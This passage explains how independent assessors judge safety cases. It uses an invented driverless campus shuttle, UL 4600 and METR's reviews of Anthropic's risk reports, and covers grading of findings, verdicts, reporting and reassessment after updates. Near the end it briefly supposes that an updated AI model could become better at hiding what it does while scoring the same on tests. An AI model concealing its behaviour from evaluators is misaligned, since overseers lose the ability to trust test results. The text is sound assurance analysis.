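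Access mattered more clearly after reviewers raised an objection. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could only record that a system model or hazard analysis was missing. METR could ask Anthropic for an explanation, and the answers sometimes resolved the objection and sometimes revealed a new problem. The best example is the correction about the chain of thought, which changed the report and would have been very difficult to reach from public documents.

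But when METR drops an issue because of something Anthropic told it in confidence, readers can't check the reason and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also chose its reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and in 2026 it could veto publication of METR's reviews. It did not use the veto, and METR reports only one small change for confidentiality, to the wording of a minor issue in March. Anthropic had also agreed that METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would have been hard to conceal. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. DeepMind's reviewers were less dependent on the company but got less information from it.

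These reviews are too few to show how much access matters. They involve two developers and two groups of reviewers. METR wrote all three of the reviews with good access, and two of those concern the same model and the same survey. The documents reviewed also differed in their models, claims and purposes. A team with full access might still have given DeepMind's case a poor verdict, and reviewers who set out to prove the models unsafe might have judged Anthropic's reports more harshly.

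Unlike the pollution audits in Gujarat, these reviews also can't be checked against the true level of risk, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. A few months without a catastrophe are compatible with both a very low risk and a moderate one. Researchers could still give the same safety case to two similar teams, show only one of them the unpublished evidence, and compare the faults each team finds.

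## How the verdict is reached, reported and kept current

The invented shuttle's developer has to move one of the two brake controllers, because the drawing showed both under one floor panel, where a single leak could disable them. Its engineers spend early September working out where to move it, so they postpone the work that would have supplied the ten missing items of evidence. The people responsible for the two missing claims also miss their deadlines. On 18 September, the developer submits version 0.8 of the safety case unchanged as its final version and asks for a verdict that would still let the service open on 1 October.

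The assessors have already found five claims that the evidence doesn't support. They have also rejected one of the developer's four reasons for setting a requirement aside. Requirement 24 covers how the vehicle gives way to emergency vehicles, and the developer marked it "not applicable" because the loop is closed to outside traffic. But a fire lane crosses the loop, and the developer recorded it in its own hazard log.

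### Grading and closing findings

Assessors grade their findings to show readers which ones matter. *Assessment Findings* (2025), from IAS, a body that accredits assessment organisations, classes a failure as major if it harms the organisation's ability to produce valid results and minor if it doesn't. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, sorts concerns about a safety case into comments and deficiencies. A deficiency would make the case unacceptable if left unresolved.

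Both schemes grade a problem by its effect on the conclusion, however easy it is to fix. The shuttle's assessors do the same, calling a finding major if it could change the university's decision and minor if it breaks a requirement but probably wouldn't change the decision. An observation is a finding that breaks no requirement.

| Finding | Grade | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Any shuttle with a safety driver would have passed the tests for claim A5 | Major | New runs in which the shuttle has to stop by itself |
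| The author of the failure analysis signed its independent review (claim B3) | Major | A review by an engineer outside the brake team |
| The reason for setting aside requirement 24 ignores the fire lane | Minor | A claim about giving way to emergency vehicles, with evidence |
| The control-room clock runs four minutes ahead of the shuttle's | Observation | Nothing required |

The second finding might have been minor if the failure analysis had been sound, but the analysis missed the leak that could disable both controllers. An independent reviewer might have caught the leak.

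A developer can close some findings without changing the system. According to NZTA's *Assessment findings*, an operator may only need to supply more information, present it differently, or write down something its staff already do. If the shuttle's developer found the attendance sheet for a second course that covered the weather rules, it could close the finding on claim C2 in an afternoon. It couldn't close the finding on A5 with paperwork, because nobody has done the tests.

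Developers can also narrow a claim until the evidence supports it. Limiting claim A3 to the test track matching the loop in June would make it true, but the top claim would then have no support for the rest of the year. The assessor should therefore check whether a reworded claim still supports the claims above it before closing the finding.

Issues raised with a safety case need to be tracked, and SKYbrary's *Safety Case Evaluation*, written for aviation regulators, includes a template for recording them. The assessor should decide when a finding is closed, because otherwise the developer would be judging its own corrections.

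### Why 55 per cent is not a verdict

With five claims unsupported, two missing and one reason rejected, 8 of the shuttle's 40 requirements are unmet. Another 10 await evidence, and 22 are met. The last figure can be set beside the two from July:

| What counts as met | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The case contains a claim, or a reason why the requirement doesn't apply | 38 | 95% |
| The same, leaving out claims that rest on planned evidence | 28 | 70% |
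| The assessors have checked the evidence or the reason and accept it | 22 | 55% |

All three rows describe the same version of the safety case. Only the third depends on anyone having read the evidence.

Like the July figures, 55 per cent is a poor summary, because a single unmet mandatory requirement prevents conformance however high the percentage.

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, give formulas that show why an average misleads here. They assign each statement two numbers from 0 to 1. Belief measures how far the evidence supports the statement, and plausibility is the highest that belief could rise if more evidence arrived. If each premise covers only part of a conclusion, they take a weighted average. If every premise is necessary, they multiply. Leaving out their allowance for doubt about the reasoning itself, the second rule is:

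belief in the conclusion = belief 1 × belief 2 × … × belief n

plausibility of the conclusion = plausibility 1 × plausibility 2 × … × plausibility n

Conformance fits the second rule, because a case must meet every requirement that applies. Suppose 39 requirements are certainly met, so each has a belief and plausibility of 1, and one is certainly unmet, with 0 for both. Both products are 0, so the case certainly doesn't conform, whereas averaging would have given 0.975.

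If instead nobody has any evidence about the fortieth requirement, its belief is 0 but its plausibility is 1, because the evidence might turn out to be favourable. The products are then 0 and 1, so nobody knows whether the case conforms. A count of requirements met gives 39 out of 40 in both examples, although in the first the developer has failed a requirement and in the second it may only be waiting for a report.

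For the shuttle, both products are 0. The assessors therefore don't need to wait for the ten missing items to say that the case doesn't conform. The developer might still find good reasons to set aside some of the eight unmet requirements, but it can't set aside 33 or 38, which are mandatory.

Cyra and Górski also let assessors give an opinion in words. In one of their examples, a medical device meets most of a European directive but fails one significant requirement. They rate the claim that it conforms as "opposable", the third of four grades from acceptable to rejectable.

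### Four possible verdicts

It helps to distinguish four verdicts, because each leaves the decision-maker with different options.

| Verdict | When it fits | What the decision-maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conformant | Every requirement is met, or set aside for a reason the assessor accepts | Rely on the verdict for the stated version and use, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
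| Conformant with conditions | Only minor findings remain, and each has a limit or deadline that someone can check | Go ahead within the limits, and stop if a condition is broken |
| Not conformant | At least one requirement is unmet, with no accepted reason or workable condition | Wait, choose a less risky use, or overrule the assessor and record why |
| Not assessable | The assessor knows of no unmet requirement but lacks the evidence to judge them all | Obtain the evidence, or decide without a verdict and say so |

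Some standards make a favourable verdict a condition of release. Under ISO 26262, a product with requirements at either of the two highest integrity levels needs a positive assessment report for each release for production, according to Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*.

The shuttle's developer asks for a conditional verdict and promises to close every finding by the end of October. The assessors refuse because a condition has to protect passengers in the meantime, and a promise to write a claim about the doors would not protect anyone on 1 October. A conditional verdict is tempting for both sides because the developer gets its opening date and the assessor avoids saying no. The assessor should therefore be able to explain how each condition limits the risk.

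Developers can also abuse the verdict "not assessable". A developer with an unfavourable test report might prefer to withhold it and accept this verdict, so the decision-maker shouldn't treat "not assessable" as a mild form of approval.

The ISA Working Group expects assessors to justify their own conclusions with argument and evidence. The full report on the shuttle therefore explains every finding, but the university's managers will probably read the verdict first:

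> We assessed version 0.8 of the shuttle's safety case, for software version 3.2, against the first edition of the standard. We checked the evidence for every claim that had any. The case does not conform. It meets 22 of the 40 requirements. Eight are unmet: two mandatory requirements, 33 and 38, have no claim; the evidence for claims A3, A4, A5, B3 and C2 does not support them; and the reason for setting aside requirement 24 is wrong. We could not judge the other ten because their evidence does not exist yet. One leak could disable both brake controllers, and we have seen no evidence that the shuttle would then stop safely. This safety case does not justify carrying passengers without a driver on board, although we have not shown that the shuttle is unsafe.

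The evidence supports this verdict, unlike the July verdict, which depended on evidence the reviewer hadn't seen. The university postpones the opening and keeps running test trips with a safety driver through the autumn.

### What outsiders learn from an assessment

A UL 4600 assessment report leaves out the contents of the safety case, so a report on the shuttle could state that 22 requirements were met without mentioning the leak, the stopping distance or the developer's limit on injuries. Omitting the injury limit matters most, because developers set their own and a reader couldn't tell whether it was strict or lax.

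A company also receives no special certificate for conforming. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Outsiders can therefore conclude little when a company hasn't announced an assessment. Koopman also explained that an acceptably safe vehicle has an acceptably low rate of losses, not a rate of zero. A vehicle can therefore crash after a favourable report without the assessor having been wrong.

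When companies do announce an assessment, the public can easily misunderstand what it covered. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. It confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and satisfied ISO 15026-2.

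This is useful evidence that Waymo has a sound process for building safety cases. But the announcement doesn't claim that TÜV SÜD judged whether the taxis are safe, though someone who reads only the headline, about "independent audits of Waymo's safety case", could think so. Nor does it claim conformance with UL 4600. It also lists no findings, so readers can't tell whether the auditors raised any problems that Waymo then fixed.

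An announcement may also concern only part of an assessment. According to FreightWaves' *Independent safety review advances Gatik toward driverless truck deployment*, TÜV SÜD independently assessed two major pillars of the safety framework of Gatik, a lorry company. The favourable verdict applies only to those two pillars. Before relying on such an announcement, a reader should check which standard and edition were used, which version of the system was assessed, and whether the assessor judged the vehicle or the company's procedures.

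### Whether another assessor would agree

A verdict is less useful if it depends heavily on who gave it. No published experiment seems to have compared the verdicts of several qualified assessors who independently judged the same full safety case against a standard. The closest studies each measure something slightly different.

Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. Each student received five short arguments and rated each conclusion ten times, each time with different ratings for the premises or supporting arguments. The students then repeated 10 of their 50 ratings. Cyra and Górski discarded some questionnaires, including those with clearly unreasonable answers, and used 24.

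The students' second ratings typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 0.9 of a step on a four-step scale from acceptable to rejectable, and by 0.8 to 1.0 of a step on a six-step scale of confidence. These figures compare each student's ratings only with their own, but two people probably won't agree much more closely than one person does when asked again. Experienced assessors might be more consistent than students, but they also have to judge far longer arguments.

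In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Chowdhury tried a systematic evaluation process on two existing aviation safety cases, one of them only in part. Such a trial can show whether the process is workable, but several people would have to apply it separately to show whether it makes assessors agree.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors, though they judged security controls rather than safety cases. Both scored the strength of the same 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls and were within one point on 29. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.58 out of 1, or 0.73 if large disagreements count much more heavily than small ones.

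Most disagreements arose where a document described a control but the assessors had no separate record of it to inspect, such as a setting that forces a security scan to run. This suggests that developers can make verdicts more consistent by supplying evidence assessors can check directly, and that agreement would be lower on the shuttle's 15 requirements to argue a point, which no such record could settle.

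A difference of one step can decide a verdict when one unmet requirement is enough to prevent conformance. Suppose a safety case conforms, and an assessor has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each of those 15 arguments. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. So a developer that disagrees with a single finding should be able to ask for a second opinion on it. The shuttle's verdict is less likely to be overturned, because a second assessor could reject several of the findings and still find two mandatory requirements without claims.

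### When a verdict stops applying

A verdict covers a particular system, used in a particular place and judged against one edition of a standard. Most obviously, it can lapse when the system changes. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* explains that, under the third edition of UL 4600, the safety case has to argue that the initial vehicle "and each software update" is safe enough.

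The environment can change while the system stays the same. If the university opened a nursery beside the shuttle's loop, small children would step in front of the shuttle more often, and tests with adult-sized dummies would be less relevant.

Field data can also contradict a claim, and companies use safety performance indicators to look for this. In *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) say the indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions hold, and whether the data look as expected. When an indicator raises an alarm, the developer should find the cause and, where necessary, revise the vehicle or its safety case.

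In November, the invented shuttle brakes hard for a cyclist on a bend covered with wet leaves. The safety driver steers clear, and the log shows a deceleration of 1.25 metres per second squared, well below the 2.1 that the shuttle needs. The assessors had doubted claim A3 because nobody had surveyed the loop in autumn. Now the developer has a measurement showing that the shuttle can't stop in time on that bend. Even if the case had conformed in September, the university could no longer rely on the verdict for the whole loop.

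A new edition of the standard doesn't make the old verdict wrong. A system that conformed to the 2020 edition of UL 4600 still conforms to that edition. But independent assessors have had more to judge since the 2022 edition, and a reader who sees only "conforms to UL 4600" can't tell which edition applied.

### Deciding what to reassess

Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be safest but very expensive. The trace table offers a cheaper way if the assessor reads it backwards. Starting from the change, they find the evidence that no longer applies, then the claims that rest on it, and finally the requirements those claims answer. For the shuttle, this might give:

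| Change | Evidence that needs another look | Claims to judge again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer moves a brake controller | Failure analysis of the old layout | B2, B3 and B4 |
| The developer retrains the detection software | Detection and stopping tests on the old version | A1, A4 and A5 |
| A nursery opens beside the loop | Hazard log entries on who uses the loop | A4 and A5 |
| Leaves weaken the braking on one bend | Braking report and June survey | A3 |

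The assessor also has to check whether the top claim still follows. For example, if braking on the bend is too weak, the developer can't make the top claim follow by correcting the wording of A3.

This method finds only recorded connections. The moved controller might need a longer cable that delays the brakes, which would affect A1, but nothing in the table links A1 to the controller's position. Someone who understands the brakes should therefore look for other effects before the assessor decides not to recheck any claim. Under the CAA's rule, the assessor goes back to an earlier step if part of an assessment produces significant new information about the risks.

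AI models are harder to reassess in parts, because retraining a model can change its behaviour on tasks the developer never meant to affect. Moving a brake controller, by contrast, doesn't affect what staff learned in training. After retraining, the developer should rerun the tests that support claims about the model's behaviour. Evidence about things outside the model, such as who can use it and what happens to its logs, may still apply if those arrangements haven't changed.

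Outside reviewers also work too slowly to repeat a full assessment for every update. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 took about three weeks. If a developer updated its model every four weeks and each assessment took three, the latest model would have a current verdict for only one week in four.

One possible answer is to assess how a developer manages changes. EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD is reviewing how Einride, which makes driverless lorries, evaluates and manages safety-related changes, instead of auditing one hardware or software release. An AI developer could similarly agree with its assessor on limits for routine updates. An update might stay within them if the model gained no new tools or kinds of user and scored below a fixed level on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer would run the tests, and the assessor would repeat some of them without warning.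 Any update outside the limits would need a full assessment before release.

This would be quicker, but it depends on the tests detecting the changes that matter. For instance, a model might become better at hiding what it does and still score the same as before.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the limits allow a test score to rise by up to 3 points per update, and ten updates in a row each raise it by 2. None triggers a full assessment, yet the model now scores 20 points higher than the version the assessor examined. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version that had a full assessment, and the verdict should have an expiry date even if no update crosses a limit.
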